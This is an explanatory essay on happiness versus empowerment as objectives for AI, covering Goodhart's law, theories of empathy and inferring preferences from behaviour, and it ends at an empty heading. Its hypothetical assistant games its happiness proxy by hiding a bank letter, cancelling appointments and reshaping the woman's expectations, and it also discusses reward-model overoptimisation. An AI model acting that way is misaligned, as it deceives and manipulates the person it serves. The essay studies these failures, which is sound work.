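# Human happiness and human empowerment as objectives for an AI

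## What would it mean to give an AI happiness, or empowerment, as its objective?

Human happiness and human empowerment are two possible goals for an artificial intelligence (AI) system meant to do people good. Happiness is the older proposal. Bill Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then using what they have learned as the reward that shapes the behaviour of more intelligent machines. The empowerment proposal comes from robotics. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani's *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017) proposed that a robot should act to preserve or increase a person's empowerment, a technical term for roughly how much the person's possible actions can determine what happens next. In principle, a robot can calculate this without being told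 what the person is trying to achieve.

Suppose a family installs an AI assistant for an elderly woman who lives alone. The assistant pays her bills, moves money between her accounts, controls her heating and door locks, and books her appointments. Her family has to give it an objective.

### Objectives, policies and time

An *objective* is the quantity that designers build or train an AI system to maximise. For the assistant, it might be the number of bills paid on time, or how good the woman says her day was when asked in the evening. A *policy* is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. The assistant's policy might be to transfer money from savings if the gas bill arrives and the current account is short, and to telephone the woman's daughter if she is not up by ten. Designers rarely write out the policy. They set the objective, and training or planning searches for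 a policy that scores well on it, which is how such systems come to behave in ways nobody asked for.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a formal version. For each policy, the environment determines the probability of every possible outcome, and a reward function assigns each outcome a number. A fully capable agent picks the policy with the highest expected reward, which is the sum of each outcome's reward multiplied by its probability. If one policy gives the woman a 90 per cent chance of a day worth 6 and a 10 per cent chance of a day worth 1, its expected reward is 5.5, and the agent chooses it over a policy that guarantees a day worth 5. The paper calls such reward functions consequentialist because they score outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them. Happiness and empowerment are both consequentialist in this sense, since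 they score the condition in which the person ends up. An assistant trained to copy what a good human carer does would have a different type of objective.

Conditions change over time, so the family also has to decide how far ahead the assistant should look. The *horizon* is how far into the future an agent's plans, or a measure of options, extend. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of rewards with each further step into the future. The agent adds up today's reward, γ times tomorrow's, γ² times the next day's, and so on, so an agent with γ near 1 is patient.

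A small difference in the discount factor γ can change what the assistant does. Suppose a course of balance exercises causes the woman 10 units of discomfort today and gives her 20 units of benefit a year from now, and the assistant plans in days. At a discount factor of 0.99, each unit of benefit a year away counts for 0.99 to the power 365, or about 0.026. The total benefit then counts for about half a unit, so the assistant doesn't book the course. At 0.999, each unit counts for 0.69 and the total comes to almost 14, so the assistant books it. Neither "make her happy" nor "empower her" specifies which discount factor the family should use.

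### Proxies and Goodhart's law

No sensor measures how well the woman's life is going, so the assistant gets a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what one wants to increase. The proxy might be her evening score out of ten, or the number of smiles the kitchen camera detects. Designers can also have a machine learn the proxy. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, designers fit a neural network to records of which of two alternatives a person chose, and derive the reward from that network.

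A proxy can be inaccurate without doing any harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines a proxy as misspecified when it does not rank outcomes in the same order as the true goal. An evening score that was two points too high every day would still show correctly which days were better, but it would be misleading if it put a day of flattery above a day of useful physiotherapy.

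*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a proxy to come apart from what it stands for once someone optimises it hard. A worked example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the mechanism with three possible outputs of a text generator. Its numbers serve just as well for three ways in which the assistant might fill an evening:

| Evening plan | How often it comes up | True worth | Superficial appeal | Proxy score |
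|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her sister visits | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Television | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| An hour of flattery | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The proxy score is 0.6 times the true worth plus 0.4 times the superficial appeal. On ordinary evenings the proxy seems to work, because the sister's visit beats television on both the proxy and the true measure, and flattery rarely comes up. Suppose the assistant draws one or more plans at random and carries out the one with the highest proxy score. With one draw, the average true worth of her evenings is 0.74. With four, it rises to 0.84, because the assistant usually finds the sister's visit. With a hundred, it falls to 0.47, because the assistant nearly always finds the flattery as well.

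Something similar happens in language models, which developers commonly train against a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually reduce performance as measured by a better reward model.

Some proxies remain useful under heavy optimisation, despite Goodhart's law. According to results reviewed in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), this depends largely on how the proxy's errors compare with the true goal at the extremes. Further optimisation keeps helping if the highest scores come mainly from very good outcomes, but becomes useless and then harmful if they come mainly from very large errors. The agent's ability also matters. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under the conditions they set,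 random or simple behaviour is safe and the danger comes from extraordinary competence. A clumsy assistant pursuing high evening scores would do little harm.

### One assistant under three instructions

Suppose first that the family tells the assistant to raise the woman's reported happiness. Much of what it does will be welcome. It keeps the house warm, notices that she is low on Sundays and arranges for her sister to call. But its objective is the number she gives in the evening, which it can also raise in other ways. It can ask her just after her sister's call. It can hold back the bank's letter about the fall in her savings, and cancel the hospital appointment that frightens her. If it plans far enough ahead, it can lower her expectations until she gives a nine to days she would once have found empty. Hibbard came to acknowledge this last possibility as the flaw in his own idea. *The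 Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012) describes how an AI rewarded for people's "long-term life satisfaction" would modify people so that it could satisfy them more easily.

Suppose instead that the assistant's objective is to satisfy the woman's preferences. It must first work out what she wants from her behaviour, words or situation, which is called *preference inference*. She has twice refused to look at a smaller flat and keeps missing her physiotherapy, so the assistant stops mentioning the flat and drops the physiotherapy. It is probably right about the flat, but it may well be wrong about the physiotherapy, since she might be staying away only because the bus stop is too far to walk to. Her attendance record would be the same whether she didn't want to go or couldn't get there. Even when the assistant infers her preferences correctly, it will help her do some things that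 make her no happier, such as sitting through a painful reunion because she thinks she ought to go.

An assistant told to widen what she could still choose to do does not need to determine whether she would rather travel or stay at home. It renews her passport, keeps part of her savings where she can reach them, and finds a physiotherapist who makes home visits, because steady legs are useful either way. It shows her the bank's letter, since she cannot act on a loss she does not know about. It protects her *future optionality*, the range of futures she could still choose to bring about, which is the informal idea behind empowerment.

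Another difficulty, specific to empowerment, is that the calculation depends on how far ahead the AI looks. Salge and Polani call this time horizon the "central free parameter." They write that a robot with a short horizon might catch a person who is about to fall into a pit, but that it would need a massively longer one to account for things that are undesirable now and advantageous later. An assistant that looks one month ahead would see only a loss of options in a hip operation that keeps the woman in bed for six weeks, though the operation may be the best choice available when the assistant looks five years ahead.

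All three assistants would mend a broken boiler, but they would act differently if the woman decided to give half of her savings to her grandson, knowing what she would be giving up. The assistant that serves her reported happiness would send the money if giving would cheer her up, and find reasons to delay if she was likely to fret afterwards. The one that serves her preferences would send it. The one that widens her options would have reason to stall, because she could no longer use the money for anything else and its instruction attaches no value to the use she has chosen.

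There is some evidence from existing assistants that what people approve of can differ from what leaves them in charge of their lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chat assistant, looking for exchanges that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind appearing in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for these effects received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval was well below average where users had visibly acted on the assistant's words or moral verdicts, which they often said they regretted, but it stayed above average where they had come to believe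 something false.

Users chose whether to leave a rating, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so we cannot tell from them whether users would have disliked a better answer. Sharma and colleagues add that the pattern may reflect a genuine wish to defer. Their notion of disempowerment also differs from the one in robotics, because it concerns whether people see their situation accurately and act on their own values, whatever their circumstances. A prisoner could therefore count as empowered, though Salge and Polani's measure would give the same prisoner a low score.

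### The argument for empowerment

The disagreement about the cheque rests on a distinction between what a person wants for itself and what she wants as a means to something else. The woman wants her sister's company for itself, but she wants a bus pass for the places it takes her. Some things are both, as walking may be. People who propose happiness as an objective usually offer it as an end, something worth having whatever else it leads to. People who propose empowerment don't need to claim that options are good in themselves, so long as options are useful for nearly every end a person might have. But an assistant that maximises a means has no built-in reason to let anyone use it up.

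The argument for choosing empowerment over happiness begins with how people judge what is good for one another. They use *empathetic simulation*, which means imagining themselves in another person's situation and attributing their own reaction to that person. The woman's daughter, deciding whether to pass on the bank's letter, imagines opening it herself, alone, at her mother's age. A machine may lack this ability. Its designers can't make up for the lack by telling it to maximise happiness, because the word covers passing moods, satisfaction with life as a whole and other things, not a single quantity. But almost any goal is easier to reach with more options, so a machine could do a person good by increasing her options, without knowing her goal. (A related claim, *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals find the same means useful, such as resources and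 survival.)

Hibbard proposed human happiness as the objective for an AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in *Magical Categories* that a machine could learn a concept that fits every example of a smile it has seen and still differs from the one Hibbard meant. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* as a measure of an agent's control over its own surroundings. Salge and Polani turned this measure into a guide for how robots should treat people, and Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, extended the idea to AI more capable than any human.

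Every step of this argument is disputed. People also judge what is good for one another by asking, and by knowing what others in the same position tend to like, so they may rely on simulation less than the argument assumes. Hibbard rejected Yudkowsky's objection, arguing that a super-intelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than people do. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he also remarks that humans learn what others value by being close to them for a long time, and he sees no reason for pessimism about much more intelligent machines doing the same. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, challenges the assumption that empathy is a special module which evolved separately. If empathy grows out of ordinary reward learning, there is less reason to expect machines to lack it.

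Critics also question whether giving a person more options serves their good. One reader replied to Cannell that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves, so an AI that seeks only to empower them would have different goals for them than they have for themselves. An AI would also still need some understanding of people to empower them. Salge and Polani point out that to calculate a person's empowerment, a robot must pick out the human in its surroundings and model what that human can perceive and do. They loosely call this capacity a "proto-empathetic" perspective. The assistant would not need to know what the woman wants from a trip to the shops, but it would have to know that she cannot manage the stairs.

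## How do people judge what is good for someone else?

The daughter judges what is good for her mother without starting from a definition. She imagines opening the bank's letter in her mother's place and feels a jolt of worry. Her mother has lived through leaner years and frightens less easily, so the daughter assumes her mother would worry a little less. She decides that the letter would spoil her mother's afternoon, but that finding out later that someone had hidden it would hurt her more.

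### Simulating another person

Empathetic simulation of this kind has four steps. The judge imagines being in the other person's situation, with that person's beliefs and wishes. She runs her own emotions and decision-making on these imagined inputs. She keeps out whatever only she knows or wants (the daughter may know, for instance, that the markets have since recovered). Then she attributes the resulting reaction to the other person. *Simulation Theory*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the decision-making system as running "off-line" here, because the judge uses its output to make a judgement about someone else, not to act herself. She needs no principles about how minds work, much as an engineer can test a model wing in a wind tunnel without solving the equations of airflow.

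Simulating another person's feelings does not always make someone kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* distinguishes empathy from sympathy, which is concern for another person that requires no matching feeling, and from personal distress, in which someone else's suffering simply makes the observer feel bad. A hospital visitor who vividly imagines a patient's pain may want to relieve it or to leave the ward.

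The idea that people understand others' feelings by reproducing or imagining them is old. David Hume wrote in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that "the minds of men are mirrors to one another". Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), thought imagination was central. When our brother is on the rack, Smith argued, we cannot learn what he suffers through our senses, and we form an idea of it only by "conceiving what we ourselves should feel in the like situation". In the early twentieth century, the German philosopher Theodor Lipps proposed a more bodily mechanism, in which an observer who sees an angry face tends to imitate it and so comes to see the anger in it. The English word "empathy" dates from 1909, when the psychologist Edward Titchener used it to translate Lipps's term *Einfühlung*.

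Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman revived the idea in the 1980s as simulation theory. They disagree about what happens in the mind of the person judging. On Goldman's version, the daughter notices what she feels in the imagined situation and then attributes that feeling to her mother. Gordon denies that she infers anything about her mother from herself. On his version, she imagines being her mother and looking at the letter, without attending to her own state at all. Heal is mostly concerned with reasoning, and holds that we work out what someone will conclude about a problem by thinking about the same problem ourselves.

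### Working it out from a theory

According to the theory theory, the main rival to simulation theory, people understand one another by applying general knowledge about minds. The daughter bases her prediction on her knowledge that losing money worries people, that worry fades, and that her mother hates secrets. Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that simulation reduces to this kind of theorising. If someone pretends to be a suspension bridge and asks what she will do when the wind blows, her answer can only be as good as her knowledge of physics. Goldman replied that a person simulating another person, unlike one simulating a bridge, is running the same kind of process as the one she wants to predict, so she doesn't need to know how it works.

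Psychologists have since given the theory view a mathematical form, the *naive utility calculus*. An observer assumes that people act to maximise their utility, meaning the rewards they obtain minus the costs they incur, and infers what they want from what they do. *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality* (Davis, Carlson and colleagues, 2023) describes the two parts of the model. One is a rule that predicts a person's choices from their rewards, beliefs and concern for others. The other is Bayes' rule, which the observer uses to infer these from the person's choices.

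The woman's missed physiotherapy shows how the inversion works, and how heavily its result depends on knowing the burden of each option. Suppose an observer thinks she is equally likely to value a session at 8 units or to hardly care and value it at 3, and puts the burden of the trip at 5. If staying at home is worth 0, the net value of going, U, is 3 if she values the treatment and −2 if she hardly cares. People don't always take the better option, so let the probability of going rise with U as 1/(1 + e^−U). A woman who values the treatment would then miss about 5 per cent of sessions, and one who hardly cares would miss 88 per cent. After one missed session, the observer's confidence that she values it drops from 50 per cent to 5. But suppose the observer knows that the bus stop is a long walk away, and puts the burden of the trip at 9. Even a woman who values the treatment would then miss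 73 per cent of sessions, and the same absence would only lower the observer's confidence to 42 per cent.

Davis and colleagues applied the model to consideration for others. In their experiments one person takes treats from a shared supply, and a second person gets whatever remains. The chooser's utility is a weighted sum:

U = w₁ × (own reward) + w₂ × (the other person's expected reward)

An observer who knows what the chooser likes, and what the chooser thinks the other person likes, can infer from the choice how much weight the chooser gives the other person's reward (w₂). Participants' judgements fit this model across four experiments, and simpler models couldn't explain them.

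When the chooser does not know what the other person likes, people think it more considerate to leave one treat of each kind than two of the same. The model cannot reproduce this judgment if rewards just add up, because any two treats then have the same expected value. Davis and colleagues therefore assumed that a repeat is worth only a fraction ρ of a first treat's average value r, so two alike are worth (1 + ρ)r and one of each is worth 2r. So people already think it considerate to leave someone a choice when their tastes are unknown, an intuition close to the one behind empowerment.

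### Evidence that separates them

Exercise can test whether people judge others by simulation or from theory, because it makes someone thirstier without changing her general knowledge about thirst. It should therefore affect only judgements made by simulation. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that Van Boven and Loewenstein ran at a campus gym. They randomly assigned people to complete a survey just before or just after vigorous exercise. The survey described three hikers lost without food or water. Among those surveyed before exercise, 57 per cent thought that thirst would trouble the hikers more than hunger, compared with 88 per cent of those surveyed afterwards. When people predicted how they would feel in the hikers' place, the figures were 61 per cent before exercise and 92 per cent after. In the statistical analysis, exercise affected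 judgements of the hikers only through these self-predictions. In another of their studies, 79 per cent of participants asked to imagine the feelings of stranded hikers mentioned putting themselves in the hikers' place.

*We don't project our visceral states* (Bownds, 2012) summarises work by Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth in which people outdoors in winter overestimated how much the cold bothered others, and people who had eaten salty snacks without water overestimated others' thirst. Both effects vanished when the other person held opposing political views. If being thirsty merely brought facts about thirst to mind, as a defender of the theory view could argue, it should affect judgements about everybody. *Projection of visceral needs* (Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer, 2017) reports that projection grew when researchers made participants thirsty and left the thirst unquenched, and also examines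 similarity to the other person as a condition for projection. The pattern suggests that people simulate those they regard as like themselves and judge everyone else differently.

Errors of prediction, by contrast, seem to be evidence against simulation. If the daughter predicts by running her own decision-making, she should reproduce even the quirks of human choice that she has never noticed. If she relies on a theory, gaps in the theory should lead to wrong predictions. Nichols, Stich and colleagues built experiments on this contrast, which they discuss under the name "cognitive penetrability". People who do not own an object, for example, underestimate how much they would value it if they did, according to research that Van Boven and colleagues review. This seems to be a problem for simulation theory, because the people making the predictions have the same mental machinery that produces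 the effect. A simulation theorist can reply that imagining ownership fails to produce the feeling of ownership, so the machinery works properly but receives the wrong input. The reply is plausible, but it also makes simulation theory harder to refute.

Findings about the brain are consistent with people using both simulation and explicit reasoning. *Empathy* (Zaki, 2014) reviews evidence that sharing another person's state and reasoning explicitly about it use different brain systems and often compete. Supporters of simulation frequently cite mirror neurons, cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another act. Critics answer that this response may result from understanding the action rather than produce that understanding. The naive utility calculus also leaves room for both processes, since it needs a starting guess about what people find rewarding, and a judge's own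 tastes are an obvious source.

### Comparing one person's good with another's

Suppose the daughter has one free afternoon, and both her mother and a widowed neighbour would like a visit. She has to judge who would gain more from it, which she can't do just by knowing that both would enjoy it.

In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins denied that comparisons of different people's satisfaction state facts. We can observe that one person prefers tea and another prefers coffee, but we cannot observe which of them is more satisfied. In 1938 he retold the story of an official who explained Bentham's principles to a high-caste Brahmin, who objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he concluded that scientific demonstration could not settle the disagreement. He considered it an ethical principle to treat people as equally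 capable of satisfaction.

People's choices don't show who gains more, either. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* explains that a person whose preferences among gambles satisfy four conditions behaves as if she were maximising the expected value of a utility function. But that function is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, meaning we can replace U with aU + b, for any positive a, without changing her choices. If a visit adds 2 units on the mother's scale and 3 on the neighbour's, the neighbour seems to gain more. If we multiply the mother's scale by ten, she gains 20, but her choices stay the same. An economist who refuses to compare people can endorse changes that help someone and harm nobody, but can't decide how the daughter should spend her afternoon.

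John Harsanyi proposed that one person could make the comparison by imagining being each of the people involved. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler, 2014) summarises his method, in which a spectator ranks "histories", the possible lives that particular people might lead. The daughter asks how it would be to receive a visit as the neighbour, with the neighbour's tastes and habits, rather than as herself in the neighbour's flat. Then she supposes that she has an even chance of being either woman, and asks which of the two she would rather have the visit go to. Her preferences among such gambles yield a single utility function that covers both lives and provides the comparison.

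This procedure depends on assuming that the neighbour's pleasure is as strong as the daughter's would be if she had the neighbour's tastes. Harsanyi held that, after allowing for differences of taste, upbringing and the like, we should assume that people's basic psychological reactions are much the same. He thought it gratuitous to suppose a hidden difference between two people who are alike in every relevant way we can observe. The burden of proof therefore falls on the Brahmin, who can offer no evidence for his factor of ten. Harsanyi's assumption wouldn't have satisfied Robbins, because it doesn't measure anything. Harsanyi also assumed that all spectators would arrive at the same ranking. If two well-informed spectators rank the same pair of lives differently, there is no evident way to choose between their rankings. Adler keeps the idea of extended preferences but substantially revises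 Harsanyi's account.

Goldman (1995), in *Simulation and interpersonal utility*, brought the problem back to psychology. According to *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered* (2014), Goldman claims both that ordinary people compare utilities by simulation and that simulation is reliable for this purpose. The experiments with hikers lend some support to the first claim, at least when people judge one person at a time. Reliability is much harder to establish. We can check whether the daughter correctly predicts that her mother will prefer a visit to a phone call, because her mother will choose, but we have no independent way to measure how the strength of her mother's pleasure compares with the neighbour's. The case for reliability has to rest indirectly on the similarity of human bodies, nervous systems and reactions, which is Harsanyi's assumption with some biological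 support.

The assumption is less reliable when the other person is unlike the judge. The neighbour, for example, might be a man who has lived alone by choice for forty years. If the daughter, who loves company, pictures herself in his flat, she feels lonely and sends him a visitor he doesn't want. She can correct for this by imagining that she has his taste for solitude, but she still has to judge how much he enjoys an undisturbed afternoon. Because she doesn't share that pleasure, she estimates its strength from a different one, perhaps what she feels when her own house is full. She can't tell from the simulation whether the estimate is right. Historians have the same trouble with a medieval knight, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Peter Winch. An interpreter can't easily imagine being the knight without first learning a great deal about his culture.

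People readily imagine themselves in someone else's place, even when their own experiences are very different. Van Boven and colleagues asked 139 students to think about either Tom, who had survived testicular cancer, or Sheila, whose son nearly died during childbirth. The students then rated how far they had mentally changed places with that person, from −3 (not at all) to +3 (a great deal). Women's average rating was 2.17 for Sheila and 1.27 for Tom, while men's was 1.73 for Tom and 0.98 for Sheila. About half of the students listed an experience of their own that they considered similar, such as a serious flu, an unfaithful boyfriend or an unfair grade. Even a closely matching experience may not help people understand someone else much better. In another study, new mothers felt that they understood other new mothers better than pregnant women did, but they were no better at identifying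 what those mothers were thinking.

### How accurate are these judgements?

The gym experiment shows that the two groups could not both be right about the hikers, but not which group was. Van Boven and colleagues argue that people in a calm state underestimate how much hunger, fear or embarrassment would change their own behaviour, and then make the same error about others. In one study, people predicted whether a stranger would dance in front of an audience for five dollars. Across several such studies, people who were not facing a performance themselves overestimated how willing others would be to perform. The daughter, comfortable at home, may likewise overestimate her mother's willingness to attend a frightening appointment.

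People's current feelings can also bias their judgement of someone else's. Giorgia Silani and colleagues (2013) gave pairs of volunteers pleasant or unpleasant things to touch and asked each to rate the other's feelings. When the two experiences differed, volunteers' ratings were biased towards their own feelings. The bias grew when the researchers disrupted the right supramarginal gyrus, a region of the brain. People therefore seem to use a separate process to keep their own feelings out of their simulation of someone else's, and this process can fail while the rest of the simulation works.

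Telling people to adopt a stranger's perspective doesn't seem to help them judge that stranger more accurately. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on social understanding, along with a survey in which about 68 per cent of 336 people predicted that participants would do better if they put themselves in the other person's shoes. In the first fifteen experiments, participants judged strangers from photographs or short videos, either with an instruction to adopt the stranger's perspective or with no special instruction. Those without it were already good at some tasks, typically naming the emotion on 18 to 20 faces out of 24, and very poor at others, spotting lies no better than chance. The instruction made people slower, less egocentric and, overall, slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Few of the individual experiments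 showed a clear drop and one showed a gain, so it is safer to conclude that the instruction didn't help than that it did harm.

Photographs of strangers provide little information about their perspectives, so nine further experiments used people who had just talked to each other, or couples who had been together for eight to eleven years on average. They predicted each other's opinions and taste in films, jokes and activities. Perspective taking again did not improve accuracy, and errors were slightly larger overall (by 0.16 standard deviations). In the last experiment, accuracy improved when participants could learn the other person's perspective through conversation, but not when they imagined it.

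The experiments measure what deliberate effort adds to whatever people already do, so they don't show that simulation is worthless. Participants without the instruction were free to simulate, and the hiker study suggests that many people do so unprompted. Eyal and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if each had assumed that the other's were the same as their own. Projection works well when two people are much alike, and correcting it can make predictions less accurate. But a judge who differs from the other person needs information that she doesn't have and can't get by imagining harder.

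All of these tests have an answer key, such as the emotion an actor posed or the rating a spouse gave, but there is none for judging what is good for someone. The psychologist Martin Hoffman gives the example of a child who plays happily, unaware that doctors have diagnosed a serious illness. An observer who imagines the afternoon with the child's beliefs feels joy, while one who imagines how the child would feel on understanding the situation feels sorrow. Both observers have imagined the child's feelings competently, but they react differently because they are judging different things.

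Formal models leave the same question open. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) explain how children could learn to weigh different people's interests, and represent each person's welfare by a single number. That number can stand for pleasure and harm, but also for achievement, knowledge, liberty or income. The daughter can decide sensibly about the bank's letter without choosing among these, because she knows her mother well and most of these measures favour the same decision. She would have to choose if someone asked her to write down the quantity she had been estimating so that a machine could maximise it.

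## Can an AI infer what people want in the same way?

When the daughter decides what to do about the bank's letter, she predicts how her mother will react, weighs that reaction by a standard her mother would mostly accept, and wants things to go well for her. A good daughter usually does all three, but they are separate. A con artist can predict how his victims will react without caring about their welfare, and a devoted nephew can have no idea what his aunt would like. Designers who want a machine to take the daughter's place therefore have to ask about prediction, standard and motive separately.

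### Many wants fit the same behaviour

The best-known method for teaching a machine what someone wants is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from the policy a person follows. This requires some model of how the person gets from what she wants to what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link the *planner*, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all of the person's biases and forgetfulness as well as her good sense. An observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R from it.

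Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an AI cannot infer what people want from observation alone. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that maps the reward function to the policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy.

Suppose the elderly woman eats a slice of cake whenever someone offers it, and an hour later says she wishes she hadn't. Most people would conclude that she likes the taste, cares more about her health, and gives in to temptation. But three much stranger accounts, built from planners and rewards that appear in the proof, fit her behaviour just as well:

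| Account of the woman | Reward for eating / refusing | Reward for voicing regret / keeping quiet | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Always takes the higher reward |
| Perfectly irrational cake-hater | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Always takes the lower reward |
| No preferences at all | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Follows fixed habits |

Suppose a woman eats cake and complains about it. She may enjoy both the cake and the complaining, she may detest both and always do what she detests, or she may have no preferences and do both mechanically. All three explanations predict the same behavior, but they call for different help. An assistant should order more cake if she enjoys it and keep cake away from her if she detests it. If she has no preferences, it makes no difference what the assistant does.

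Watching her for longer would not show which account is right. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the problem to having two physical theories that make exactly the same predictions. It doesn't matter which theory is right, because a physicist can use either one, but the choice of account matters a great deal to the woman because the assistant will act on it.

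The assistant's policy could score far below the best achievable score. This gap is called the policy's *regret*. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function it can't rule out would give it at least half the worst regret possible.

Observers normally avoid this problem by assuming a planner. The observer who took a missed physiotherapy session as a sign that the woman didn't value it had assumed that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. If we reverse that assumption, going has a net value of −3 for a woman who attends 95 per cent of her sessions, and her attendance record is consistent with this.

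### Why the simplest explanation does not help

The usual scientific preference for the simplest theory that fits the data does not rule out the strange accounts, although they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. By this measure, the strange accounts are almost as simple as a correct account can be. Applying the planner to the reward function in any correct account reproduces the woman's behaviour, so no account can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The account with no preferences is that description plus a line that sets every reward to zero. The cake-lover's account instead adds a line that gives a reward of 1 to whatever she is about to do.

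The sensible account is probably longer, because it also has to say which of her actions are mistakes and how serious each one is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of those buyers would have to state how much of each offer came from bias and how much from liking chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of their argument as a conjecture. Their evidence is that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, between people in one culture, and even within one person. Some participants in a study of gambles, for example, changed their minds when researchers argued with them. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could always design a language in which the sensible account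 is a single character. Nobody has managed to define which languages are reasonable.

An AI also can't distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite by choosing the simplest explanation. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the sensible account of the woman, and reverse the planner so that it seeks low rewards wherever it used to seek high ones, the new account describes a woman who hates the taste of cake and would like to be ill, but whose planning errors make her eat cake and regret it. This account fits her behavior perfectly and is only slightly longer than the original.

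Looking inside a person's head may help, but less than one would hope. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. She may want his money, or she may want to please him by letting him win, and in this hand the two goals are exact opposites. She calls. If we could read her reasoning and found that she had worked out the odds from the cards, we would conclude that she wants the money. If she had relied on Bob's confident manner, which suggests that he holds the one hand that beats hers, we would conclude that she wants to please him. But we can draw these conclusions only if we know which part of her reasoning represents the cards and which represents Bob, and nothing in her brain labels the parts. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong reports a stronger result, that even complete knowledge of someone's algorithm would not determine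 what she wants or how rational she is.

An assistant could ask the woman whether she wants cake. *Normative assumptions* points out that people sometimes lie, mislead or leave things out. A machine that learns only from behaviour would treat her answer as one more action, like eating. If its designers tell it that sincere regret reveals what people really want, it can immediately rule out the explanation that she is a rational cake-lover. But the designers supplied that rule, and it needs exceptions, such as when she tells a formal but beloved relative how much she likes his present.

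### Why people agree about one another

People face the same problem as the machine, yet almost everyone would give the same account of the woman and her cake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share *normative assumptions* that they did not learn from observation. These are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong proposes that humans have an *empathy module* that models other people's motives and rationality. On his account, the module is much the same in everyone and gives similar results when people apply it to themselves. This resembles simulation theory, but Armstrong uses it to explain why people agree, not why they are accurate.

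Armstrong supports the idea by pointing out that people also attribute motives to the wind, the stars and the stock market. If the module were pure logic, it shouldn't make this error. He thinks that weakening it would reduce such errors but cause more mistakes about actual humans. He concludes that the module is a product of human evolution, and that humans and intelligent aliens would misjudge each other's motives no matter how much information either side had.

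A commenter on *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* replied that nobody needs a special module to learn what a doorknob is. A learner sees ten situations in which people use the word and attaches it to what they have in common. It could learn "motivation" the same way from clear examples, such as a person in a normal state of mind who says she wants to do something. Some cases would be borderline, as some are for doorknobs. Armstrong answered that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas goals are interpretations we put on agents, and that two very different interpretations can be equally valid.

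The commenter responded with the example of a new factory worker who shadows a colleague called Alice. Several times a day, Alice announces that the Big Machine is "flooping" and hits it. When she does, the machine is usually making a certain noise, and it usually has a loose belt or a gear out of place. The worker gradually learns what flooping is, though neither he nor Alice could define it. The commenter argued that aliens could learn the concept of wanting in the same way if they saw enough examples labelled "wants to take a walk" and "wants to be accepted".

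The two positions are closer than they sound, because the theorem concerns a learner that has only behaviour, while the commenter also gives the learner people's own interpretations of it. Those interpretations serve as labels, and they contain shared assumptions that the behaviour lacks. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people explain, excuse and argue about each other's motives, so they have far more labelled examples than the commenter asked for. The designers still have to decide that the machine should go by these labels, but that is much easier than writing a theory of human rationality.

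Armstrong's worry still largely applies to borderline cases. A learner can agree with people about every ordinary example and still draw the boundary in a different place, and a machine that optimises hard is likely to reach situations unlike those examples. People often have no settled answer about such cases themselves. If medication makes the woman placid and she stops asking to go out, her family may disagree about whether she has stopped wanting to.

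### Inferring wants that nobody has shown

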